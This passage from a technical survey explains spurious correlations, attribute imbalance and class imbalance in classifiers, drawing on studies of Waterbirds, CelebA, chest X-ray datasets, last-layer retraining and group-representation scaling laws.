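If $r$ is 1/16, the attribute has a weight of at least 0.5. Switching the attribute of an aligned example then lowers its score by at least 1, which is the entire margin of the examples nearest the boundary. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and the switch has little effect. A stronger correlation leaves fewer conflicting examples, which lowers $r$ and raises the lower bound on the weight.

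### The statistical skew

For linear models, gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin classifier only after infinitely long training. Nagarajan and colleagues stopped training earlier and found that the classifier still put some weight on the spurious attribute, even in the four-corner task, which has no geometric skew.

The model comes to rely on the spurious attribute because its loss shrinks exponentially as the score for the correct label rises. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so each pushes the weights equally hard. If the attribute agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the examples, the net push on its weight is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. For a 95% correlation this is 0.9, compared with 1 for the core feature. Later, the examples where the attribute conflicts with the label have the higher loss and reduce the attribute's weight, but by then all the losses are small, so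 the corrections are small too.

The four-corner task is simple enough to solve by hand for an attribute of ±1. The two pushes balance when $p\,e^{-w_{\text{sp}}}=(1-p)\,e^{w_{\text{sp}}}$, so the attribute's weight settles at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.47 for a 95% correlation. The core feature's weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time $t$:

$$\frac{w_{\text{sp}}}{w_{\text{core}}}\approx\frac{\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}.$$

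Reducing the ratio from 20% to 10% takes nearly 1,600 times as much training. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds that also shrink as $1/\ln t$ for every easy task without a geometric skew.

In the four-corner task, the leftover weight does not visibly reduce accuracy once the core feature outweighs it. It does reduce accuracy when the attribute is stronger at test than in training, or when the core evidence is weak. To measure the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with an aligned attribute and one with a conflicting attribute. They duplicated the aligned copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones by 10 to 1. Duplication does not move any points, so it cannot create a geometric skew. On both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained on the duplicated set were less accurate when the attribute changed at test.

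These two skews need different corrections. Group reweighting undoes the effect of duplicates, so it should remove the statistical skew. But it keeps every example, so it does not change the maximum-margin classifier. Group subsampling discards aligned examples and reduces both skews. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* extends this framework by interpreting existing robustness methods as solutions to the two problems.

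### Memorisation in large models

An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size while giving every group equal weight in training. For CelebA, they widened a small image network. For Waterbirds, they fitted a linear classifier to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network.

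| Dataset | WGA of the best small model | WGA of models that fit every training image |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% for the largest |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |

The larger models had higher average accuracy on both datasets. Without group weights, small and large models alike had poor WGA.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by counting how many examples a model has to memorise. A model can use the attribute and memorise the conflicting examples, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues does, or it can use the core features and memorise every example whose core features are misleading. If the core features are noisy, they mislead on a fixed share of all $n$ examples, whereas the attribute fails only on the $n_{\min}$ conflicting ones. Each memorised example adds to the squared size of the weights, which therefore grows in proportion to $n$ for the core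 solution and to $n_{\min}$ for the attribute solution. Training tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data, so it favours the attribute when $n_{\min}$ is much smaller than $n$. A small model cannot memorise, and when the loss is weighted by group, errors on the conflicting groups would raise it sharply, so the small model uses the core features.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this account on 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of them aligned, in which the core features were much noisier than the attribute. The best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 45%. When they removed the attribute's signal or made the groups equal in size, larger models did better than small ones. They also proved that a sufficiently large linear model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, while a small one with group weights misclassifies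 less than a quarter. However, the proof requires at least 2,000 aligned examples for every conflicting one, and Waterbirds has only about 19, so the simulations are closer to practice than the theorem.

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation depends on core features being noisier than the attribute, a condition that Nagarajan and colleagues rule out. Both groups agree that a model with the smallest weights relies on the attribute when doing so leaves fewer examples to fit by other means.

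Both accounts also predict that discarding data can work better than reweighting it. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a group-balanced 3.4% of the CelebA images, and it reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy. The best small network, trained on all the images with group weights, reached 74.4%. The two networks had almost the same average accuracy.

### Which groups lose and which gain

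More recently, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derived a formula that links reliance to group errors. A network first turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a final linear layer then computes the label from them. Park and colleagues average the features within each group. The differences between groups with the same label and different attributes give a spurious direction, and the differences between groups with the same attribute and different labels give a core direction. When the conflicting groups are the worst, the worst-group error is

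$$E=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\,c_{\text{spur}}\,m_{\text{spur}}-\tfrac12\,c_{\text{core}}\,m_{\text{core}}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the length of a direction, $c$ is how closely the final layer's weights align with it, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For the aligned groups, the first term has the opposite sign.

When the core product $c_{\text{core}}m_{\text{core}}$ is 3 and the spurious product is 0, every group has an error of 6.7%. If the spurious product is 2 instead, the error rises to 30.9% in the conflicting groups and falls to 0.6% in the aligned groups. The conflicting groups belong to different classes, so a spurious correlation harms part of each class and helps the other part. Class imbalance would harm a whole class, and in Waterbirds it adds to the errors on waterbirds on land.

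### What ordinary training has learned

In Park and colleagues' terms, a network could fail because its features hardly separate the birds or because its final layer gives too much weight to the background. Only the first problem requires better features.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by training networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background, then evaluating them on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey.

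| Training images | WGA on ordinary images | WGA on birds against grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds against grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any conflicting images could recognise the birds once the background was removed. The network in the last row, trained on grey images, had no background to use as a shortcut, yet on ordinary images it did about as badly as the network trained with a 95% correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds must have lowered its accuracy, so a WGA near 75% does not by itself imply that a network learned the shortcut.

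Blanking out part of an image is an imperfect test because the blank may look like one of the attribute values. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also fitted a new linear classifier to the networks' features, using data in which all groups were equally common. They used artificial images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut and a harder image in the bottom half as the core feature. When the shortcut predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks had a WGA of zero. The new classifier still recovered the core feature with high accuracy when the bottom image showed a digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. The networks started from random weights, so this result does not depend on pretraining.

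Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the procedure as a general measure of feature quality. They trained networks in several ways, replaced each final layer with one fitted to group-balanced validation data, and compared the WGA before and after. On Waterbirds, group DRO led ERM by 90.6% to 68.8% before the replacement, but afterwards ERM had 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across their image and text datasets, no group method beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points once both had new final layers.

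The gains of group DRO must therefore come mostly from better weights in the final layer rather than better features. Replacing the final layer did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their final-layer weights were already close to optimal. Similarly, stopping training early often raised the WGA of group-weighted networks considerably but made little difference once the final layer was replaced. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 when they averaged over datasets with spurious correlations. It also fits the theory of the skews, which describes linear classifiers on given features, such as the final layer.

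On Waterbirds, however, ERM contributes little to the features. The usual starting point is a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Izmailov and colleagues trained only a new final layer on such a network, and it reached 88.2% WGA. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds as well raised this only to 92.9%, while a network that started from random weights was not competitive. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning. Training the rest of the network made more difference on their other datasets.

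### Last-layer retraining as an algorithm

Kirichenko and colleagues call their correction Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). In its main version it works as follows:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set, without weights for groups or classes.
2. Discard the final layer and compute the features of every validation image.
3. Keep all validation images from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
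4. Fit a new final layer to these features by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty drives many weights to zero, which helps because there are few images and many features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are ten such layers, and use the average of their weights.

The penalty strength is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it by fitting on one half of the validation set and testing on the other, then refit on the whole set. The method needs attribute labels for the validation images but not the training images.

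The table gives their 2022 results. In CivilComments, a model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and the attributes are mentions of groups of people. The averages weight each group by its share of the training set.

| Dataset | WGA, ERM | WGA, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
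| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The aligned groups make up 95% of the weight in the Waterbirds averages. Because the average fell by 3.9 points while the worst group gained 18, accuracy on the aligned groups must have dropped by about 4 to 5 points. A drop is expected when a model stops using a shortcut that helped these groups, although fitting the final layer to a small sample could also have contributed.

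### The balanced validation set of Waterbirds

Without attribute labels, DFR can balance only the classes, which leaves a spurious correlation in place. Even so, SubpopBench seems to show that DFR can work without them. With attributes unknown to the algorithm, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 89.0% for DFR and 69.1% for ERM.

The validation set probably explains this result. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) confirms that each class in it appears equally often on both backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances all four groups. If the benchmark's DFR fits its final layer to the validation set, as the original method does, it gets group-balanced data without needing attribute labels. The validation set has this balance because Sagawa and colleagues used the attribute when they placed the birds on their backgrounds.

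Several results support this explanation. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, also from 2023, studies class-balanced retraining on held-out data without attribute labels. SubpopBench includes CRT, which refits the final layer on class-balanced training data. The table compares the WGA of both methods with that of DFR.

| Final layer | Attributes known | Waterbirds | CelebA |
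|---|---|---|---|
| CRT, from Yang and colleagues | no | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| DFR, from Yang and colleagues | no | 89.0% | 73.7% |
| Class-balanced held-out data, from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) | no | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| Group-balanced validation data, from Kirichenko and colleagues | yes | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Attribute labels add almost nothing on Waterbirds but about 15 points on CelebA. We would expect this difference if sex and hair colour are still associated in the CelebA validation photographs, as they should be in an ordinary sample from the same collection.

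The 12.7-point gap between CRT and DFR on Waterbirds may not come entirely from the balanced backgrounds, because using held-out images also helps. A network that has already fitted its training images makes few errors on them, which leaves a new final layer little to learn from, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data works markedly worse. On CelebA, the same gap is only 4.1 points. If held-out images help about as much on both datasets, most of the gap on Waterbirds comes from the backgrounds. But full balance may not be necessary. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* varied the share of worst-group images while keeping the total constant, and found that even a small share produced a substantial gain.

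A developer whose held-out data came from the same source as the training data should therefore expect a result closer to CelebA's than to Waterbirds'. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* similarly objects that methods claiming to need no group labels still select models using validation sets that involve unrealistic assumptions.

### Attributes that remain in the features

Last-layer retraining changes how a network uses its features but not the features themselves. If changing only the background moves the features by a vector $\delta$, the score of a final layer with weights $w$ changes by $w\cdot\delta$. This change is zero if $\delta$ is zero, meaning the features don't encode the background, or if $w$ is orthogonal to $\delta$, meaning the features encode the background but the final layer doesn't use it. Park and colleagues' formula has the same structure, because the spurious product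 is zero when either factor is zero.

Izmailov and colleagues measured how much information about the background remains in a network's features by fitting a linear classifier to predict the background instead of the bird. Its WGA was 91.4% on the features of an ordinarily trained network. Replacing the final layer does not change this figure, so a network can identify birds with a WGA above 90% from features that can be used to predict the background about equally well. Training on Waterbirds had no consistent effect on how easy the background was to predict. Training on CelebA made sex harder to predict in many of the networks.

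Other methods try to change the features too. Park and colleagues add a training penalty that reduces both the length of the spurious direction and the final layer's alignment with it. Their method needs attribute labels for the training set, and it reached 91.2% WGA on Waterbirds in 2025. DFR had reached 92.9% in 2022 with the features of plain ERM. Quite different treatments of the attribute can therefore produce similar scores, though the experiments differ too much in data and tuning to rank the two methods.

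A background that remains only in the features does not harm the network's predictions if nobody changes the network after the correction. But if someone refits the final layer or fine-tunes the network on new data with the same correlation, both skews can restore the weight on the background. The background also matters when other classifiers reuse the features. If the attribute is sensitive, its presence in the features is a privacy risk. For example, anyone with access to the features of a face or a chest X-ray may be able to infer the person's sex, even if the original classifier no longer uses it.

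The final layer may also be unable to separate the attribute from the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on ImageNet networks, which tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, the standard network classified it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Refitting the final layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Refitting the final layer thus could not remove most of the reliance on texture. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, similarly found on medical data that DFR can improve the accuracy of the worst group and still remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

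## When an attribute is rare but tells nothing about the label

A rare attribute can lower accuracy even if it predicts nothing about the label. In the attribute-imbalance example, the ideal prediction does not depend on the background, but a real model has only 100 birds on water to learn from. Waves may hide a bird's feet, and reflections may blur its outline. A model that misclassifies such birds is making an estimation error, which more examples would reduce, rather than relying on a shortcut.

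### Which groups suffer

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, give a simple case in which the model predicts a number instead of a label. Two groups share the same relation between $d$ features and the outcome, but each group has its own constant. If the model fits both by least squares, its expected squared error on group $g$ is

$$s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n_g}+O\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)\right),$$

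where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise, $n_g$ the number of training examples from the group and $n$ the total. Every example helps to estimate the shared relation, so that part of the error shrinks with $n$. Only the group's own examples help to estimate its constant.

In a classifier, such a constant shifts the threshold between the labels. Suppose the best threshold for birds on water lies 1.5 standard deviations from the average bird of each class, which gives 93.3% accuracy on both. If a sample of 100 birds moves the threshold by half a standard deviation, accuracy falls to 84.1% for one class and rises to 97.7% for the other. Another sample may move it just as far the other way, in which case each class's accuracy averages 90.9% over the two samples.

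A rare attribute value therefore lowers the accuracy of every class that appears with it, at least on average over many training sets. A spurious correlation harms one class on land and the other on water, while class imbalance harms one class on both backgrounds. These three patterns can be hard to tell apart in a single training run, because estimation error may by chance fall mostly on one class.

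### The scaling law

Rolf and colleagues propose a general formula for how a group's error depends on the training set. They group examples by attribute value alone, so here a group is all birds on water, whatever their label. The expected loss on group $g$ is approximately

$$r_g=\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g.$$

The first term is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. Its size depends on $\sigma_g^2$, and $p$ sets how fast it shrinks. The second term is the error that examples from any group can reduce, with $\tau_g^2$ and $q$ in the same roles. The last term, $\delta_g$, is the error that remains however much data there is. If the attribute is irrelevant and the model treats it as irrelevant, $\sigma_g$ is zero. If each group has its own separate model, $\tau_g$ is zero. The formula applies only above some minimum group size, so it does not cover a group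 with no training examples.

With the invented values $\sigma_g^2=\tau_g^2=1$, $p=q=1/2$ and $\delta_g=0.02$ for both backgrounds, the law gives the following error rates.

| Training set | Land images | Water images | Error on land | Error on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 8.5% | 15.2% |
| 800 more land images | 1,700 | 100 | 6.8% | 14.4% |
| 100 more water images | 900 | 200 | 8.3% | 12.1% |
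| Same total, balanced | 500 | 500 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Balanced by subsampling | 100 | 100 | 19.1% | 19.1% |

In the original set, the error on water consists of 10 points from having only 100 water images, 3.2 from having only 1,000 images in total, and 2 that no amount of data can remove. Adding 100 birds on water lowers it by 3.1 points, while adding 800 birds on land lowers it by only 0.8. Collecting a balanced set of the same size as the original helps even more. Balancing the existing set by discarding 800 images makes both errors much worse. Group subsampling raised WGA on the real Waterbirds because it removed a strong correlation, which this set doesn't have.

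Rolf and colleagues also derive the share of each group that minimises the average error in use. If group $g$ makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of the inputs in use, and $p$ is the same for all groups, its best share of the training set is

$$\alpha_g^{*}=\frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_{h}(\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}.$$

With the values above, if 10% of the birds the model sees in deployment are on water, 19% of the training images should show birds on water. Even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should therefore over-represent the rare background, because the model has the most to learn there.

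Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets. The one closest to a pure attribute imbalance contains photographs of birds, horses, cars and planes, which the model classifies as moving by air or land. The attribute is whether the subject is an animal or a vehicle, and both labels are equally common within each group. The fitted $p$ was 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles, so halving the group-specific error takes roughly four times as many images from that group. The total number of images had almost no separate effect. However, for book reviews grouped by genre, reviews of the other genre helped substantially.

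The law is better for describing trends than for choosing group shares. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues fitted it to 2,500 reviews from each of two genres and used it to choose each genre's share of a larger dataset. On average, this gave a lower worst-group loss than equal shares or population shares. But when they planned a dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for the same genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten random pilot samples. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, also found such fits unstable and used straight lines instead.

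### Why weights add no information

After group reweighting, the model still trains on the same 100 images of birds on water, but any peculiarity in one of them now counts nine times as much as a peculiarity in an image of a bird on land. If losses vary equally on both backgrounds, the reweighted average over the 1,000 images is as noisy as a plain average over 360 images, 180 from each background. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that a different mix of training data gives an estimate with the same expected value and less noise, unless the weights only compensate for how much losses vary within each group.

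Weights can still help when a model cannot fit both backgrounds well, because they shift the trade-off towards the rare one. In the experiments by Rolf and colleagues, reweighting and group DRO helped most when a group had a very small share of the training images. A well-chosen mix of data helped more, and reweighting increased the loss on the book reviews.

The most direct remedy is to collect more examples from the rare group. Where that is hard, developers can use augmentation, which adds altered or artificial examples. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) adds synthetic chest X-rays to real training data with 25,141 examples from white men but only 1,221 from Asian women. However, a generator also has to learn from data what a disease looks like in a rare group, so having few real examples may limit it too.

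Better features can help too, because a model that already recognises birds in many settings needs fewer examples of birds on water. In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared networks of the same design pretrained on different image collections. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, WGA was 49.4% after pretraining on the standard ImageNet collection of 1.2 million images, 69.9% with a version of 14 million, and 82.7% with 3.6 billion Instagram images. Waterbirds also has a strong spurious correlation, so not all of the gain can be attributed to handling rarity better. But they also found that balancing the groups while the network learns its features gave a small gain on datasets with attribute imbalance.

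Another approach is to average the predictions of several models, which cancels some of their chance errors. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) reports that this helps the worst-performing groups most, even when the attribute is under-represented. But *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that averaging can also make error rates less equal between groups, and *OxEnsemble* (2025) notes that improvements are not guaranteed. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the models make because of something unusual about the 100 birds they were trained on.

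### Sex imbalance in chest X-rays

The best-known experiment on a rare attribute varied the proportion of women in the training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained networks to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays. They used a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and 56.5% of the images were of men. They built training sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women and tested each model separately on men and women. They gave both sexes the same number of images of each disease, so sex did not predict the label. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of 48,568 images each.

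Larrazabal and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Models trained on one sex consistently did worse on the other. This tests an unseen attribute rather than a rare one, but the result for a rare attribute was similar. When one sex made up 25% of the training set, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Balanced training was not significantly worse for either sex than training on that sex alone, so beyond a certain share, images of the other sex were about as useful as more images of the same sex. They saw the same tendency in CheXpert, with 27,147 images per split, and with two other network designs.

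Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?*, repeated the experiment with tighter controls. They used only one image per patient, because some patients in the NIH dataset had as many as 184. They trained models on 0%, 50% or 100% women and compared performance on six diseases recorded in both the NIH and CheXpert datasets. The share of women affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but did not explain all the differences. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, models did better on men in the NIH data, even when trained only on women, but better on women in CheXpert.

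Breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed, so Weng and colleagues tested whether it explained the gap. They cropped the lower two fifths of every image to remove the breasts, but the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax models on each dataset and tested them on both. The large gap between men and women appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever dataset the model had trained on. Something about those images must therefore contribute to it, perhaps the labels, the image quality or visible treatment such as chest drains.

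A 2025 study by Alloula and colleagues suggests that the effect of a group's share depends on the attribute and on what the network has already learned. They refitted trained networks on datasets of constant size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Across chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, the slope of a group's accuracy against its share ranged from 0 to 0.14, or 14 points over the full range. In the chest X-rays, the balance of patients' ages made no difference. In the skin images, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when refitted without any of them.

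Alloula and colleagues explain the variation by how far apart the groups lie in the network's features. For images with the same label, they measure the total variation distance, the largest difference between two groups in the probability of any event. It is 0 if the groups have identical features and 1 if they do not overlap. When this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, they prove for a fixed set of features that

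$$\left|\Delta\text{Acc}_g\right|\le 2\varepsilon+\left|\Delta\text{Acc}\right|,$$

where $\Delta\text{Acc}_g$ is the change in a group's accuracy between two training mixes and $\Delta\text{Acc}$ the change in overall accuracy. If two groups look alike to the network, examples of one serve almost as well as examples of the other. In two general-purpose radiology models, the features differed more by the angle of the X-ray than by sex or race. Balancing the angle raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing sex or race had little effect.

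This does not refute the findings of Larrazabal and colleagues, who trained whole networks not previously trained on chest X-rays. Alloula and colleagues mostly refitted only the final layer of networks that had already learned from both groups. When they trained whole networks, a group's share of the training data affected its loss up to ten times as much. Examples from a rare group thus seem to matter mainly while the network is learning its features.

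### Difficult groups and wrong labels

A model may perform badly on a rare group for reasons other than the group's rarity. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a model did better on men than on women in three datasets, and worse on under-represented younger and older patients. Too few examples could explain the age pattern, but a survey of existing data cannot rule out that disease is harder to see in these patients. Differences in disease prevalence can also distort such comparisons, so *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) rebalances its test set before comparing groups.

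In the scaling law, intrinsic difficulty is part of $\delta_g$. If half the photographs of birds on water are too distant to show the bird clearly, about half will be unclear in a larger sample too. In Rolf and colleagues' fit for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, the error for men would still be 16% with unlimited data. The fitted floor for women is zero, but the exponent is only 0.018, so ten times as many women in the training set would reduce their group-specific error by just 4%. Alloula and colleagues likewise found that some of the groups with the lowest initial performance hardly improved as their share of the data increased.

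Wrong labels set a limit even for a perfect model. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the test labels in a group are wrong, in a task with two labels, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes. A model whose true accuracy is $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\eta)+(1-a)\eta.$$

If 10% of test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. Balancing the training data does not correct the test labels. Reweighting may do harm if a rare group's training labels are unreliable, because it gives the errors more influence.

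Chest X-ray datasets probably have this problem, since software extracts many of their labels from written reports. Weng and colleagues note that the software can record "no change from previous" as "no finding", even if the earlier scan showed a disease. When they chose each patient's image at random instead of preferring one labelled with a disease, performance fell considerably. They take this as evidence that the "no finding" label contains many errors, especially in the NIH dataset.

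### What the benchmark results mean

In 2023 Yang and colleagues concluded from SubpopBench that existing algorithms bring little improvement under attribute imbalance. They based this partly on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. With attributes unknown, the worst-group accuracy (WGA) was as follows.

| Dataset | ERM | Best of the 17 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
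| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6% | 68.7% |

Both gains are smaller than the variation between training runs. But without attributes, the balancing methods can balance only the classes, which are almost equal in size in MultiNLI and split about 60 to 40 in MIMIC-CXR. The methods had little imbalance to correct, so their results give almost no evidence about whether balancing the attribute would help.

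Group DRO does seem to help on MultiNLI. When Yang and colleagues gave the algorithms the attributes and chose the settings by test results, group DRO reached 76.0%, compared with 66.8% for ERM. This gain may not come from handling rarity better, because MultiNLI also has a spurious correlation between negation and contradiction. Only about 7% of its 206,175 training pairs contain a negation. If negation were unrelated to the label, each class would have about 4,800 such pairs, but the smallest group has 1,521. The published figures imply that about three quarters of the pairs with a negation are contradictions, so a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction would usually be right on these pairs in training.

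Yang and colleagues list MultiNLI only under attribute imbalance, while Kirichenko and colleagues, among others, use it to test methods against spurious correlations. Both descriptions are correct. Negation is strong evidence of contradiction when it occurs, but its overall correlation with the label is weak because most pairs have no negation, and its absence is only weak evidence about the label. Accuracy on each group would help show which problem matters more. Rarity alone should lower accuracy on pairs with a negation for all three labels, whereas a shortcut should raise it on contradictions and lower it on the other two.

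MIMIC-CXR has a weaker correlation, with a Cramér's V of 0.15, but none of its attribute values is very rare. The attribute combines race and sex, and even the smallest group of one label and one attribute value has 7,846 training images. A lack of examples may therefore not explain why WGA stays near 69%. The label is "no finding", the kind of label that Weng and colleagues found unreliable in two similar collections. If many test labels are wrong or the images are ambiguous, no balancing method would raise WGA much.

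## When a class is rare

The CheXpert chest X-rays have the same kind of label as MIMIC-CXR, but only about one image in ten belongs to the smaller class. In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained a network on them with ERM and got a WGA of 41.7%. Sampling both classes equally often raised it to 74.3%. CheXpert's attribute, which combines race and sex, is almost unrelated to the label (Cramér's V of 0.03), so there was hardly any measured correlation to remove.

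### Why every group in a rare class suffers

The recall of a class is the share of its examples that a model labels correctly. It equals the average accuracy of the groups in that class, weighted by their size:

$$\text{recall}(y)=\sum_a P(a\mid y)\,\text{Acc}(y,a).$$

A class's recall is a weighted average of the accuracies of its groups, so WGA cannot exceed the lowest class recall. A model that correctly classifies only 47% of a class has a WGA of at most 47%, even if it is equally accurate on every attribute value.

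Recall is low for a rare class because the common class is usually the better guess when an image is ambiguous. In Pan and colleagues' model, the best classifier for 900 landbirds and 100 waterbirds ignores the background, yet making the classes equal in size raises worst-group accuracy by 18.3 points. Lowering the original classifier's threshold for predicting "waterbird" has the same effect.

### What changed on CheXpert

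Yang and colleagues tested several methods on CheXpert that use the class labels but not the attributes. ReSample samples each class equally often, ReWeight gives the rare class more weight in the loss, and SqrtReWeight is a milder version of ReWeight. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies well, and LDAM uses a larger margin for rare classes. DFR refits the final layer, here on class-balanced validation data.

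The table shows the paper's results when attributes were known only for the validation images. The recall column is calculated here from two figures the paper reports, the average accuracy and the mean of the two recalls, assuming the test set has the same 90-to-10 split as the training set.

| Method | Recall of the worse class | WGA | AUROC | Average accuracy | Lowest class precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
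| LDAM | 38% | 34.5% | 85.5% | 90.1% | 47.6% |
| Focal loss | 47% | 42.1% | 86.5% | 89.3% | 44.7% |
| SqrtReWeight | 72% | 68.5% | 86.3% | 83.5% | 33.3% |
| ReSample | 77% | 73.0% | 85.9% | 77.6% | 27.2% |
| ReWeight | 79% | 73.8% | 86.2% | 79.2% | 28.6% |
| DFR | 79% | 75.4% | 86.0% | 78.9% | 28.5% |

Focal loss has almost the same WGA as ERM. From focal loss to ReWeight, WGA and the recall of the worse class both rise by about 32 points. In every row, WGA is only 3 to 5 points below that recall. Differences in recall between race and sex groups within a class therefore hardly changed, and nearly all of the gain came from better recall for the class as a whole.

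The AUROC results support this reading. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the images, not on how readily it predicts either class. It stays within one point across the table, so the networks separated the classes about equally well but differed in how readily they predicted the rare one.

CheXpert may also contain unrecorded correlations, for example with medical devices visible in the image. Class balancing does not directly remove those either, because it gives every image in a class the same weight. A device that appears in 60% of one class and 20% of the other keeps those shares after balancing.

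LDAM and focal loss are standard methods for class imbalance, but neither helped here, so a method's category is a poor guide to its effect. The size of the gain is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of pretrained networks, Yang and colleagues report 59.2% for ERM on CheXpert with the same kind of network, 17.5 points above their main result. DFR reached 75.4% in that comparison too, which reduces its advantage over ERM to about 16 points.

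### The same algorithm with classes and with groups

Class balancing removes almost all of the disadvantage of the worst groups in CheXpert, which is unusual. In other datasets, an attribute adds a further disadvantage that class balancing does not remove. For each group, the table below gives the number of training examples with the same attribute but the other label, divided by the number of training examples in the group. The counts for CelebA and CivilComments come from Idrissi and colleagues, who simplify the CivilComments attribute to whether a comment mentions any of eight groups of people.

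| Group | Original data | After class balancing | After group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | 48 | 8.4 | 1 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 62 | 19 | 1 |
| Waterbirds, landbirds on water | 5.7 | 19 | 1 |
| CivilComments, toxic without a mention | 11.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| CivilComments, non-toxic with a mention | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 |

For blond men, the ratio of 48 is the product of two factors. The first is 5.7, because blond hair is rare, and the second is 8.4, because most blond celebrities are women. Class balancing removes only the first factor. On Waterbirds, class balancing helps waterbirds on land but hurts landbirds on water.

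Yang and colleagues ran ReSample and ReWeight both ways. Their results also depend on how they chose the training settings, so the table shows ERM under each rule for choosing them.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Classes balanced, settings chosen by worst-class accuracy | Classes balanced, settings chosen by validation WGA | Groups balanced, settings chosen by test WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM (no balancing) | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
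| Waterbirds | ReSample | 70.0% | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| Waterbirds | ReWeight | 71.9% | 72.5% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | ERM (no balancing) | 57.6% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| CelebA | ReSample | 74.1% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| CelebA | ReWeight | 69.6% | 81.5% | 89.7% |
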